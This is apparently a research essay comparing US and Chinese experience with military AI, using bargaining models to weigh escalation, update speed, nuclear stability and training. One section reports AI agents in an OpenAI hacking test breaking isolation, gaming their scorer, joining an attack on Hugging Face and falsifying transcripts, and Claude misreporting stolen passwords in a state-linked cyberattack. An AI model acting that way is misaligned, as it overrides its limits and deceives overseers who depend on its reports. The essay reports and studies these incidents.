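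The war has also tested the belief that faster strikes bring victory. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the military uses these systems mainly to produce as many targets as possible, and that leaders have confused the pace of strikes with victory. In July Cooper reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted the list of targets, but in November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. The United States now has a lot of experience finding targets quickly, but the war suggests that this may do little to settle a conflict.

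Some of what US military analysts learned from using Anthropic's model Claude may already be out of date. Hours before the bombing of Iran began, President Trump barred government agencies from using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to remove it, after a dispute with the company over mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Pentagon officials say Grok was used to fire 2,000 missiles at Iran* (Sunil, 2026) reports that by June the Pentagon had confirmed that xAI's model Grok had supported targeting in the war. "Supported targeting" could mean anything from summarising reports to recommending what to hit. Either way, an analyst who had learned where Claude tended to go wrong would have to learn the same about Grok.

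The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 would make such changes routine. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, asks for new models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release. It accepts "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning that a model may not reliably do what its users intend, because it considers them less serious than the risks of moving too slowly. A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't set by law.

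The same strategy should give American forces much more practice. One project, Swarm Forge, pairs elite units with technology companies to test new ways of fighting with and against AI. Another, Ender's Foundry, improves simulations. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may also lose funding. American units will therefore use AI more often but have less time to become familiar with any one model.

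Suppose a model makes one dangerous error in every 5,000 reports and a unit carefully checks 20 reports a day. If a new model arrives after 90 days, the unit will have checked 1,800 reports, with only a 30 per cent chance of seeing even one dangerous error. If the unit kept the same model for two years, the chance would be about 95 per cent. The newer model may make fewer errors, which could justify the change, but the unit will know less about the errors that remain.

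### China's army and the "peace disease"

China's last major war was its invasion of Vietnam in 1979, so even a soldier who fought in it at 18 is now about 65. According to the defence site 19FortyFive, the war lasted about a month, China suffered heavy casualties against a more experienced army, and the fighting exposed serious weaknesses in China's forces. Border clashes with Vietnam continued through the 1980s, but they were too small for Chinese forces to learn how to run a joint campaign.

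General Zhang Youxia, one of the few senior officers who had fought in that war, lost his post in early 2026. *There Is No Substitute for Combat Experience* (2026), an opinion piece in Providence, argues that Xi Jinping's removal of his top commanders left a vacuum in the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The PLA probably lost little experience that would help it use AI. Fighting as a junior infantry officer in 1979 would not have taught Zhang whether to trust a targeting program, though it may have made him more sceptical of confident plans.

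The PLA worries about its inexperience too. In a 2018 editorial quoted by the South China Morning Post, its newspaper wrote that "peace disease has been a common symptom in our military for decades," meaning the complacency of soldiers who never expect to fight. The complacency also affects training, and the high command had begun sending inspectors to drills because some officials were falsifying the results. If falsification is common, exercises are a poor substitute for combat experience, and any AI that the PLA trains on its exercise records will learn from false data.

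Dennis Blasko, a former American military attaché in Beijing, told a US congressional commission that since 2006 the PLA has expressed doubt in its self-assessments about whether it could win a modern war. PLA writers sum up these doubts in slogans such as the "Five Incapables", which describes officers who can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy their troops or deal with the unexpected. Blasko notes in War on the Rocks that none of these general assessments appear in the defence white papers that China writes for foreigners. That suggests the criticism is sincere, though it may be exaggerated, since commanders also use it to make people train harder.

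Chinese analysts disagree about how much the Americans' combat record is worth. The National Interest's *Fog of War* summarises the argument of one sceptic, Zhao, who says that the United States has beaten only small, weak countries. He credits its victories to good theory, rapid innovation, modern equipment and efficient command. He thinks the main danger of a long peace for China is complacency.

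RAND (2025) gives less weight to equipment. In 1894–95 the Chinese fleet had better ships than Japan's but lost to a more skilful enemy. The same paper notes that many experts overestimated the Russian army in 2022. Russia's experience also supports Zhao's point. Its forces had been fighting in Syria since 2015, but years of bombing rebels with few air defences had not prepared them for Ukraine.

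### Chinese exercises with AI and uncrewed systems

Without a war to learn from, the PLA relies on training. An instructor at its naval academy in Dalian calls training the "most direct preparation for military struggle", according to the Takshashila Institution's *Train For A Fight* (2026). Some of this training is demanding. In a 2014 series of exercises at Zhurihe, Inner Mongolia, the unit playing the enemy beat the visiting brigades six times out of seven.

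AI is central to the PLA's plans. CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023) describes the PLA's aim of "intelligentization", which means building AI and other new technologies into all of its forces to gain an edge over the United States. In 2021 the PLA's newspaper reported that an AI opponent had beaten an experienced fighter pilot in a simulator. In 2024 researchers at a military college described a program that played the supreme commander in computer war games. That same year, Chinese state television showed a robot dog with a rifle on its back during an exercise with Cambodia. A parade in Beijing in September 2025 included uncrewed aircraft, undersea drones and ground robots.

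Parades show that China can build these machines, but not whether ordinary units can fight with them. Simulators make the software look better than it is, because they supply clean data and don't involve radio jamming. Outsiders also see mainly what Chinese state media choose to publicise. *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'*, a German research paper that examines Chinese-language coverage of the exercises, acknowledges that it can answer its main question only approximately.

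The "Five Incapables" give Chinese leaders a reason to want AI that advises commanders. But an officer who can't judge a situation would probably struggle to notice when the software's assessment is wrong. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, the people worst at recognising aircraft were the most likely to change their answers on an AI's advice. The PLA units that would benefit most from such tools may therefore also be the least able to check them.

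### Learning from other countries' wars

China has changed its military strategy before in response to a war it did not fight. After watching the United States defeat Iraq in 1991, it reoriented its forces towards short, high-technology wars. It has also studied the war in Ukraine closely. In 2023 Reuters reviewed almost 100 articles in Chinese defence journals and found that the writers were preoccupied with American missiles and the Starlink satellite network. A former Western intelligence official told Reuters in 2025 that Chinese officers had been behind Russian lines to draw lessons from the war. China also gets reports on how the weapons it exports perform in combat. In May 2025 Pakistan flew Chinese J-10 fighters against India, and American officials said that the jets had shot down at least two Indian aircraft.

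Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that smaller wars serve as testing grounds for the great powers. Their main example is Ukraine, where the Avengers software scans drone footage and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. That is nearly as many as the United States and Israel hit in their first month in Iran, though flagging a target is much easier than attacking it. Some Russian Lancet drones can recognise a target on their own in the last part of their flight. Russia and Ukraine have both had to make their software work despite jamming by a capable enemy, so they probably know more about AI under those conditions than the United States or China.

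Some of that knowledge may reach China. Kempkey and colleagues describe a network in which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea share battlefield lessons and develop weapons together. China supplies an estimated 80 per cent of the critical electronics in Russian drones. Kempkey and colleagues consider it almost certain that wars like this one speed up the development and spread of military AI.

They call the effect on the risk of a great-power war uncertain and possibly modest, and they accept that much of the spending on autonomous weapons may have little to do with any particular small war. They also observe that criminal groups learning from war zones have so far picked up human skills, not knowledge of AI. The same may be true of armies. A Chinese supplier can find out which components fail in a Russian drone, but it is harder to find out when experienced operators stopped trusting the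 software, because that knowledge stays with the operators and their units.

The United States has its own access to these lessons through Ukraine and Israel, but access isn't enough. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer said the Minab strike had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. If the danger was familiar in Ukraine, the Americans could have heard about it before the war.

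China has been watching the American strikes in Iran, and its Defence Ministry warned of a "technological runaway" if algorithms gain power over life and death. Chinese analysts can count the strikes and study the error at Minab, but they can't see which targets the AI proposed, how many of them American officers rejected, or whether the officers were right.

### From Iran to an equal opponent

Much of what the United States has learned should be useful against any opponent. Its military has made Maven's more than 150 data sources work together during a war, which no exercise could fully rehearse. Thousands of people now know how to fit Maven's output into a strike plan, and commanders know where the process slows down. China has no comparable wartime experience.

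The software's accuracy, however, depends on the enemy. China could jam or destroy many of the satellites and communication links that supply Maven and put out decoys designed to fool image-recognition software, while Iran could do much less of this.

Suppose the software identifies targets correctly 95 per cent of the time when nobody interferes with its data, and 60 per cent of the time when an enemy does. If an army checked the results of a thousand strikes on a weak opponent that did not interfere, it would estimate the software's accuracy at between about 94 and 96 per cent. Checking ten thousand strikes would narrow that range but would not reveal the 60 per cent figure. The army could therefore become more certain about its software without learning how the software would perform in the war that worried it most.

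The January strategy lists among America's advantages "combat-proven operational data from two decades of military and intelligence operations". Most of the fighting in that period was in places like Iraq and Afghanistan. Such data should help software to recognise a lorry on a desert road, but it will be less help in finding a Chinese destroyer among hundreds of merchant ships. Both militaries have years of peacetime surveillance of each other to draw on for that task, and China has the advantage of familiar waters near its coast. But neither side has data on how the other's ships would move when trying to hide from an attack.

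The United States therefore has experience with military AI, but it is narrower than one might assume from the number of strikes. Zhao goes too far in dismissing it, because an army that has never used such a system in a war can expect to discover basic problems in the first days. The Americans have probably found many of those already. Their particular risk is that success in Iran will make them expect similar accuracy against China.

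### Software agents that surprised their developers

For the newest systems, the public record lacks even the weak form of wartime experience. An AI agent is a program that carries out a long task by itself, using other software. Both militaries have an obvious interest in agents that can hack into computer networks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work. This was spying in peacetime, and neither government publishes accounts of its own operations with such agents.

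The developers of AI systems don't fully know what to expect from them either. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems.

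Many of the agents had tasks that nobody realised were impossible. They began looking for ways to trick the program that scored them, and the attack on Hugging Face seems to have grown out of their attempts to learn how that program worked. Together the agents did things that none could have done alone, so years of experience with single agents would have been a poor guide to what a large group would do.

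OpenAI knew these models as well as anybody, but according to its report, it did not conclude until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the incident "absolutely wild" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence.

An army that learns from its operations by reading AI agents' records might also draw the wrong lessons, because agents can falsify them. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of them, though all the changes the researchers saw were small.

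The incident is limited evidence about war. These agents were not weapons, and the impossible tasks gave them an unusual reason to cheat. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to rely heavily on often unreliable AI tools to read the transcripts. A military could also isolate its agents better. But military systems are not fully separate from commercial ones. In coverage of the false report about a Chinese ship in 2026, a former senior American official told CNN that the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", the Hindustan Times reports.

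### Which side has less experience

| Type of system | United States | China | What both lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysis and targeting | Years of use, including a large war | Experiments, with no known use in a major war | Use against an equal that attacks the data |
| Autonomous vehicles | Test flights and some combat use of related systems | Exercises, displays and exports | Combat between large autonomous forces |
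| Cyber agents | Operations secret | One reported spying campaign by a state-linked group | A public wartime record |
| Command support | Planning and ranking of targets in Iran | Computer war games | Use in a crisis with each other |

China clearly has less experience than the United States with AI for intelligence and targeting. The gap is probably smaller for command support, because American experience using AI to rank targets in Iran covers only a small part of advising a leader on whether to escalate. American commanders have not had to use an AI's advice to judge how a nuclear-armed opponent would respond to the next strike.

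There isn't enough public evidence to rank the two countries confidently on their experience with autonomous vehicles. In 2023 an AI flew an American test jet in mock combat against a crewed F-16, a more demanding test than a simulation. The American arms company Anduril says its technology, mainly for defence against aircraft and drones, was used in the Iran war, but it has not said publicly how much the equipment did on its own. China has an enormous drone industry and regularly flies uncrewed aircraft near Taiwan, but this isn't enough to establish how much those aircraft can do without a human pilot. Kempkey and colleagues report that even in Ukraine nobody has yet fielded a fully autonomous swarm.

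Experience with cyber agents is the hardest to assess, because a successful operation may stay secret for years. The two governments presumably know more about each other's agents than the public does, but perhaps not much more. METR's investigators needed OpenAI's cooperation and more than a thousand internal transcripts to work out what the company's agents had done, and neither military is likely to give its rival similar access.

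## Whether AI makes the balance between the United States and China harder to judge

In a crisis over Taiwan, the United States and China would each have to estimate how well its own AI and the other side's would work, and how the two systems would affect each other. In the bargaining model, a settlement can become impossible when the two governments' estimates are too far apart.

### Software that nobody can count

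In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Photographs from the first spy satellites helped correct this belief, and in September 1961 American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. Satellites could settle the question because missiles are large, need launch sites and don't change much between photographs.

Satellites are much less useful for assessing military AI. Scharre (2021) notes in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that analysts can't easily count AI systems as they count ships or ballistic missiles. Military spending is a poor guide too. He cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget, but most investment in AI came from private companies. Horowitz adds in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that outsiders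 can't directly observe how much autonomy a system has. For example, a drone may look the same whether a pilot or its own software is steering it.

Outsiders can estimate how many chips and data centres a country has, and companies publish test results for their commercial models. These figures help show what a country could build, but not what its forces have or how well they use it. In 2023 CNAS urged Washington to make intelligence on China's military AI a priority, which suggests that the United States did not know enough about it. Software is also easy to copy. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper about a race to build artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), warns that a skilled state may be able to steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, despite strict security. A country could then have its rival's best model without the rival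 knowing.

A government that proved what its AI can do would help its rival find a countermeasure, as with other secret weapons. Horowitz adds that information meant to reassure an adversary might help the adversary make its own AI more reliable, and therefore more effective in war.

Countermeasures make the disagreement between the two countries worse. American engineers know their targeting software better than anyone in Beijing does, but Chinese engineers know the decoys it would face. Each side has evidence that the other lacks, so both could have good reasons to be confident.

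Fey and Ramsay objected to mutual optimism because a sensible government should treat its rival's willingness to fight as bad news. This is harder to do when that willingness could have several causes. *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance* (Debs 2024) models two rational states that are each unsure of the other's military capability and resolve. The stronger state makes a harsh offer, hoping that the weaker one will collapse in the first battle. The weaker state refuses, hoping to survive that battle and then outlast an enemy that cares less about the outcome.

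Debs begins with Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Russia had about five times Ukraine's material capabilities on a standard index, and most analysts predicted a quick Russian victory. Analysts could count these forces, but the count was still misleading. His model depends on one side being much stronger, so it applies less well to the United States and China.

There is little public evidence of what Washington and Beijing believe about each other's AI. Johnson reports that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, often because they cite outdated or inaccurate figures for budgets and forces. In the bargaining model this error makes a settlement easier, since a government that overrates its rival will concede more. But it could also make Beijing more afraid of falling behind, a fear Johnson compares to the Cold War concern about a missile gap. His evidence dates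 from 2021 or earlier, before the American military used AI on a large scale against Iran.

### What an update does to old tests

In the earlier numerical example, state A began as though it had seen its weapon succeed in eight of ten trials, and state B as though it had seen the weapon succeed in four of ten. After both states watched the same 30 real trials, their estimates were 0.65 and 0.55, close enough for a deal.

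Suppose A then updates the weapon's software, and both sides decide the 30 old trials are worth only ten as evidence about the new version. At the same success rate, those ten include six successes. A's tally becomes 14 successes in 20, or 0.7, and B's becomes 10 in 20, or 0.5. If war would cost each side 0.1 of the territory, A wants at least 0.6 and B will concede at most 0.6. Before the update, any share for A between 0.55 and 0.65 would have satisfied both. After it, only a share of exactly 0.6 does, and no share would if either side discounted the old trials a little more.

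Repeated updates could stop a deal from ever becoming possible. Suppose each update cuts the value of all earlier trials to a third, and both sides watch the same number of new trials between updates. If they see six or fewer, they never gather enough evidence for a deal. If they see more than 20, a deal is always possible after the first few updates. If they see between 7 and 20, a deal becomes possible as the trials accumulate, then stops being possible at the next update. The same dispute could then be more dangerous just after an update than just before it.

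These results depend on the update weakening the evidence but not the original opinions. If A and B also became a third as sure of those opinions, their estimates would stay at 0.65 and 0.55. In practice, the opinions would probably outlast the test results. For example, an American company's release of a new model won't change a Chinese officer's belief that Americans have only ever beaten weak armies.

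Many updates also change little that matters in combat. Fixing a security flaw in a targeting system doesn't make its wartime record irrelevant, but replacing the language model that ranks the targets might. The United States and China have little shared evidence of how such systems perform in war, because China can see American strikes but not what the AI recommended. Updates therefore probably do more to keep shared evidence from building up than to make existing evidence obsolete.

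### Less time to correct a mistake

A misjudgement about AI does less harm if governments have time to discover it. Johnson argues that in the digital age, action and reaction in a conventional war follow each other faster, leaving fewer options and less time to de-escalate. He reports that some Chinese analysts fear American AI could overwhelm China's air defences and give commanders less warning of an attack.

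Scharre explains why both sides might give up some control over their forces even if neither wants to. He thinks people and machines usually make better decisions together, but machines alone are faster. In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors' autonomous weapons made faster decisions, "even if they're bad." If each side automates to keep up with the other, both lose some control and neither gains an advantage.

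Suppose two governments need 12 hours to establish that an attack was a mistake and agree to stop. Forces that exchange fire once a day can stop after one exchange, but automated forces that exchange fire every ten minutes will have done so 72 times. By then each side will have suffered real losses, and the original mistake may no longer matter to either.

Past crises have often left leaders time to choose a limited response. CNAS (2024) observes that rivals often find ways to end a crisis, and that crossing a red line doesn't make war inevitable. In January 2024 a drone launched by an Iranian-backed group killed three American soldiers, and in April Iran attacked Israel with a large number of drones and missiles. In both cases the victim waited several days before retaliating, and neither attack started a full-scale war. Leaders could lose that time if they let software respond immediately.

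Scharre compares the danger to one in the stock market, where trading programs that act within milliseconds have contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which stop trading automatically when prices move too quickly. No regulator can stop a war between the United States and China, so the two governments would have to agree on their own circuit breakers.

But AI could also give leaders more time. Horowitz points out that software that recognised a missile launch sooner would leave them longer to decide how to respond. He also notes that nuclear states already plan for rapid conventional defeat, so speed wouldn't take them entirely by surprise. Physical limits would also slow a war, since ships take days to cross the Pacific and a fleet that fires every ten minutes soon runs out of missiles. The argument about speed is therefore more convincing for cyber operations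 and air defence than for a whole campaign.

### Fear of a rival's coming advantage

Two governments can agree about both the present and future balance of power and still go to war. Suppose A and B both think that A has an even chance of winning today, and that a new AI system will raise A's chance to 0.9 in two years. Each side's losses from war would be worth 0.1 of the disputed territory. If B attacks now, it can expect 0.4 of the territory after subtracting its losses. If B waits, A will be able to get 0.8 by fighting, again after losses, so A will leave B at most 0.2. A could promise to leave B 0.4, but would have no reason to keep that promise once it had the new system.

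B therefore does better by attacking at once. A could let B have the whole territory for the two years, but that would hardly compensate B for losing most of it for decades. If A's chance of winning is p1 now and p2 later, and cA and cB are the two sides' costs of war, the danger arises when:

p2 − p1 > cA + cB

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. It doesn't require inexperience, because it could arise even if A and B both understood the AI system perfectly and had fought ten wars with similar ones. Sobek and colleagues found a similar pattern with nuclear weapons, where a state's risk of being attacked was greatest before it had finished its bomb.

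How well B can observe A's programme also matters. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) show that if B can observe A's military investment perfectly, the threat of a preventive war deters A from investing, and peace holds. If A could build the weapon secretly, it might be tempted to finish it before B could stop it. B knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence that A is building anything. They use the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as an example. AI projects are probably harder to inspect than most weapons programmes, but the resulting uncertainty comes from missing information about the rival's plans rather than from inexperience with AI.

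In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states would sabotage a rival's AI project if it seemed likely to bring lasting dominance. The sabotage might begin with cyberattacks and extend to bombing data centres. They expect this threat to deter any state from attempting to dominate the others, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation deters nuclear attack. The threat would work best if both sides knew which projects would provoke sabotage and which kinds of sabotage would provoke war. Neither the United States nor China has any experience of judging this, so inexperience could cause a preventive attack to escalate even if it didn't cause the attack itself.

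*The Manhattan Trap* adds that a state might concentrate its superintelligence project in a few places to protect it from spies, which would make it easier to destroy in one attack. The paper also cites a wargame about the race to superintelligence in which players who were behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. The game is weak evidence about real governments, because its players had to take superintelligence seriously and real leaders may not.

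Inexperience could even make preventive war less likely. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), policymakers with no concrete evidence or experience of superintelligence will probably dismiss it as science fiction. They may then underestimate the danger of AI escaping human control, but they will also see less reason to attack a rival's laboratories. On this account, learning more about advanced AI could make leaders more dangerous for a time, because they would start to believe a rival might win the race.

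The rising state could also try to reassure its rival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could convince other countries that it wouldn't use a decisive advantage in AI to crush them. This would be difficult if they were sure that the United States would gain such an advantage and wanted to exploit it. The paper treats uncertainty as more realistic, and in that case reassurance might keep them from becoming afraid enough to attack. *Hedging for Better Bets* uses a formal model to show that a declining state can also avoid preventive war by containing a rising one without fighting it, because it can learn enough about the rising state's intentions even during a large shift in power. In the model, preventive war occurs only when the rising state's goals are known to conflict with the declining state's. This result is less reassuring for Taiwan, where Beijing and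 Washington already know much of what they disagree about.

### Whether politics matters more than technology

New weapons may be blamed too much for escalation. Talmadge (2019), in *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks*, examined three Cold War cases and found little evidence that new technology is a primary cause of escalation that governments would otherwise have avoided. She describes technology as an intervening variable, meaning a link between a cause and its effect. According to South Asian Voices' *The People Behind the Guns*, she argues that the main pressures to escalate come from politics and strategy, while technology makes it easier to act on them.

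If Beijing decided it had to take Taiwan by force, AI might affect when and how it attacked, but the decision would come from its political aims. An American president who thought Taiwan mattered little wouldn't fight a nuclear power over it just because the United States had excellent targeting software. Talmadge's argument therefore counts against forecasts based on what AI can do without considering what either government wants.

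Kroenig (2021), in *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?*, also thinks the effect of new technology depends on the political situation. He expects it to reinforce stability if the United States and its allies adopt it. The Chinese government would probably disagree, because an American capability that Washington considers defensive could look to Beijing like preparation to disarm China.

The bargaining model is partly compatible with Talmadge's view. Both assume a political quarrel, but the model is meant to explain why the two sides can't settle it. If Taiwan would have caused a crisis anyway, a mistaken belief about AI could still determine whether the crisis ended in a deal or a war. Talmadge allows that technology may be necessary for escalation in some cases, and better knowledge of the technology could have prevented escalation in those cases. Her cases also can't show whether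 AI is different, since none of them involved software that might change within weeks.

### Boldness or caution

Governments that can't tell who would win may decide not to fight. Edward Geist, in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), rejects the assumption that AI will make battlefields transparent. AI could help a defender deceive sensors as well as help an attacker interpret their data. If China used AI to produce convincing decoys and false signals, American commanders couldn't be confident that they had found all of its nuclear weapons, and this uncertainty would discourage an attack.

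This argument holds only if leaders notice their uncertainty and take it seriously. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, which introduces a 2026 collection of articles, argues that new technologies are undermining the assumption of rationality on which deterrence depends. An American commander who has seen his software find thousands of targets in Iran might not ask how well it would handle Chinese decoys.

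The historical record is mixed. The cases of 1914 and the 1930s suggest that leaders are bolder when they think about the advantages they expect from a new weapon, and more cautious when they think about the harm it may do to them.

The cyber wargame by Schneider and colleagues fits that distinction, since teams with a secret way into the rival's nuclear command network took greater risks than teams that only had a weakness in their own. But the United States and China would more closely resemble the teams that had both, and nearly all of those teams attacked through their secret access in the second scenario, even though they knew about their own weakness.

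In Lamparth and colleagues' wargame, the experts' advice didn't depend significantly on the AI weapon's accuracy. If real advisers are similar, uncertainty about AI may often lead to neither boldness nor caution. There is no public evidence yet from a real crisis in which American and Chinese leaders had to depend on AI against each other.

### Whether nuclear retaliation stays secure

If both sides can retaliate with nuclear weapons, they have a strong reason to settle, whatever they believe about AI. In the bargaining model, the two sides' estimates of A's chance of winning can differ by at most 1, and the chance itself can change by at most 1. So if the combined damage to both sides from a war would exceed the value of everything in dispute, there is always a settlement that both prefer to fighting. The reason to settle is weaker if they expect the war to stay conventional.

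Horowitz also argues that a government confident it could strike back after a nuclear attack gains little by automating its warning or launch systems, and would take on new risks. He suggests this may be one reason senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear tasks. Russia, which sees its conventional forces as weaker than those of the United States, has shown more interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons, such as the Poseidon torpedo. Horowitz thinks North Korea or even Pakistan might also be tempted by automation. By the same reasoning, China would be more cautious about automation if it felt sure its nuclear forces could survive an American attack.

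AI could make China less sure that its missiles and submarines would survive an attack. Drones could watch mobile missile launchers, seabed sensors could detect Chinese submarines passing through narrow waters, and software could combine the data almost immediately. If fighting then made Chinese leaders fear they were about to lose these weapons, they might prepare to launch on warning of an attack, or allow junior commanders to launch without further orders.

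Horowitz gives several reasons to doubt that AI could do this. After finding a launcher, the attacker has to send its location to a weapon and hit it before it moves. In a disarming attack, the attacker would have to do this for every launcher at about the same time, across a large country whose army was trying to hide them. Small underwater drones have limited power and communicate poorly, so following a submarine continuously is much harder than detecting it once.

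Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 0.6 per cent chance of destroying all 100, and on average five will survive. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, it would need about a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each one. But the chances may not be independent. A cyberattack on the network that controls the launchers might disable all of them or none, and the attacker might not know which until it tried.

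Johnson argues that the danger of inadvertent escalation depends more on whether Chinese leaders believe the United States could destroy China's nuclear forces than on whether it actually could. Chinese analysts tend to overrate American AI, so they may fear that the United States has this ability before it does. China also mixes its nuclear and conventional missile forces, so it could mistake an American attack on conventional missiles for an attempt to destroy its nuclear forces.

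No state has publicly demonstrated that AI lets it track all of a rival's submarines or mobile launchers. That isn't strong evidence that none can, because a state that could would want to hide it, as the United States did when it tracked Soviet submarines in the 1960s. The war with Iran is a little more informative. Iran could still attack American forces in the region after months of bombing guided partly by AI, which suggests that even a weaker country can keep some of its weapons out of reach. However, destroying a conventional force spread across a country is a different task from finding a smaller number of nuclear launchers.

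### Whether AI changes faster than experience builds up

Armed forces have good reasons to be cautious about unproven AI. Horowitz says they want their systems to work, and leaders want to control their most destructive weapons. He also says the difficulty of fully testing AI is a major obstacle to its adoption in the American military. If armed forces wait until they understand a system before using it, new models will affect the balance of power less than their release dates suggest, and officers will have more time to learn about the models they do use.

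Scharre agrees that armed forces have strong incentives to field reliable weapons, but he points out slow bureaucracies can still rush the testing. During development of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, schedule pressure led the Pentagon to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard. In April 2000 that hazard caused a crash that killed 19 people. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from conception to its first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight. An army could similarly spend years arguing about whether to buy an AI system and then use it in war after a few weeks of tests.

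Faster progress in AI isn't always more dangerous. Horowitz expects accidents to be less likely if the technology either becomes reliable quickly or improves so slowly that armed forces don't use it. The greatest risk comes when leaders are enthusiastic enough to deploy AI that still has serious faults. The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026, with its 30-day target for new models, brings the United States closer to that situation. The strategy is stronger evidence of haste than of danger, because it doesn't establish how reliable the models will be or how many units will meet the deadline.

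It also isn't clear how much of an officer's experience still applies after an update. An officer who has used Maven for years still knows how to check a target against other intelligence when the model changes, even if he doesn't yet know the new model's weaknesses. Researchers could measure this by planting errors in the software's output and comparing how many the same officers catch before and after an update. If officers caught almost as many afterwards, experience could build up even with monthly updates. If they did no better than beginners, an army that had used AI for a decade might still go to war with no more than a month's useful experience.

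## Gaining experience without fighting a war

American and Chinese officers can learn something about their software's weaknesses without fighting each other. Realistic testing and training can correct misplaced trust in a machine, and crisis exercises can prepare leaders who have never faced a crisis. The two countries can agree on rules and notifications to set thresholds where none exist. By selectively disclosing information, they can also bring their estimates of who would win closer together.

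### Training with planted errors

Air combat over Vietnam provides some of the best evidence that training can substitute for combat experience. Before the bombing pause of 1968, US Navy fighters shot down a little more than two enemy aircraft for each one they lost. In 1969 the Navy opened the Topgun school, where instructors imitated North Vietnamese aircraft and tactics. After air combat resumed, the Navy's ratio rose to about twelve to one. The Air Force had changed its training much less, and its ratio hardly improved. The totals were small and the Navy had also improved its missiles, so training may not explain the whole difference. In 1975 the Air Force began Red Flag, an exercise in Nevada meant to simulate a pilot's first ten combat missions, which it believed were the most dangerous.

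A Red Flag exercise for targeting software would expose it to the jamming, decoys and false data that a stronger enemy than Iran would use. Trainers could also plant errors in the software's output and see who catches them. In a 2008 experiment, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had people diagnose faults in a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly. Only 24 people took part, but the result suggests that seeing a failure can make users less complacent.

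In the earlier example, the model made one dangerous error per 5,000 reports, so a unit that checked 1,800 reports before the next model arrived would probably see none. If trainers planted an error in one of every 100 reports, the unit would see 18. But officers who took the exercise as typical would think dangerous errors were about fifty times as common as they are, and might ignore good warnings. Trainers therefore have to teach what an error looks like and, separately, how rare it is. They also can't plant kinds of error they haven't thought of. Nobody at OpenAI, for example, had expected its agents to organise an attack on another company.

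Training can also produce false confidence. The Patriot crews who shot down a British jet in 2003 had practised trusting their system. A year earlier, the Pentagon held an exercise called Millennium Challenge, which cost about $250 million. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general who commanded the enemy side, sank 16 American ships, including an aircraft carrier, in a simulated surprise attack. Because thousands of troops were waiting to take part, the organisers refloated the fleet and restricted what he could do next. An officer who read only the final result would have concluded that the American plan worked.

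Even excellent training may do little to prevent escalation. Topgun taught pilots to win fights, and a government whose crews keep winning exercises may become more willing to start a real fight. Horowitz and Stam's finding about leaders who had served but never fought is consistent with this. An exercise in which the software fails and the unit loses probably does more to prevent escalation than one that goes well.

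### Exercises for presidents

In March 1982 Ronald Reagan attended a nuclear exercise and watched red dots, each marking a Soviet warhead, spread across a map of the United States. Thomas Reed, an aide who was there, recalled that within an hour the president had seen his country disappear. The following year the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff secretly played in a war game called Proud Prophet, which ended in a simulated nuclear exchange that killed half a billion people. The strategist Paul Bracken argues that American officials afterwards dropped several of the more aggressive ideas, including some for limited nuclear strikes.

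Cohen would doubt that such exercises can replace a crisis, since he thinks leaders must fear a war that could really happen. Reagan became more conciliatory towards Moscow, but the exercises may not have been the reason. He had disliked nuclear weapons for years, and 1983 brought real scares as well as simulated ones. Still, if pictures of snakes made people more cautious in the experiments Cohen relies on, simulating the loss of one's country should have at least as much effect, though nobody has measured how long that effect lasts in a head of government.

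Exercises would be valuable even if they taught restraint to only some leaders. In the earlier example, ten leaders each learn restraint from a dangerous crisis. If exercises taught half of them that lesson instead, the total risk of nuclear war would fall from about 18 per cent to about 10 per cent.

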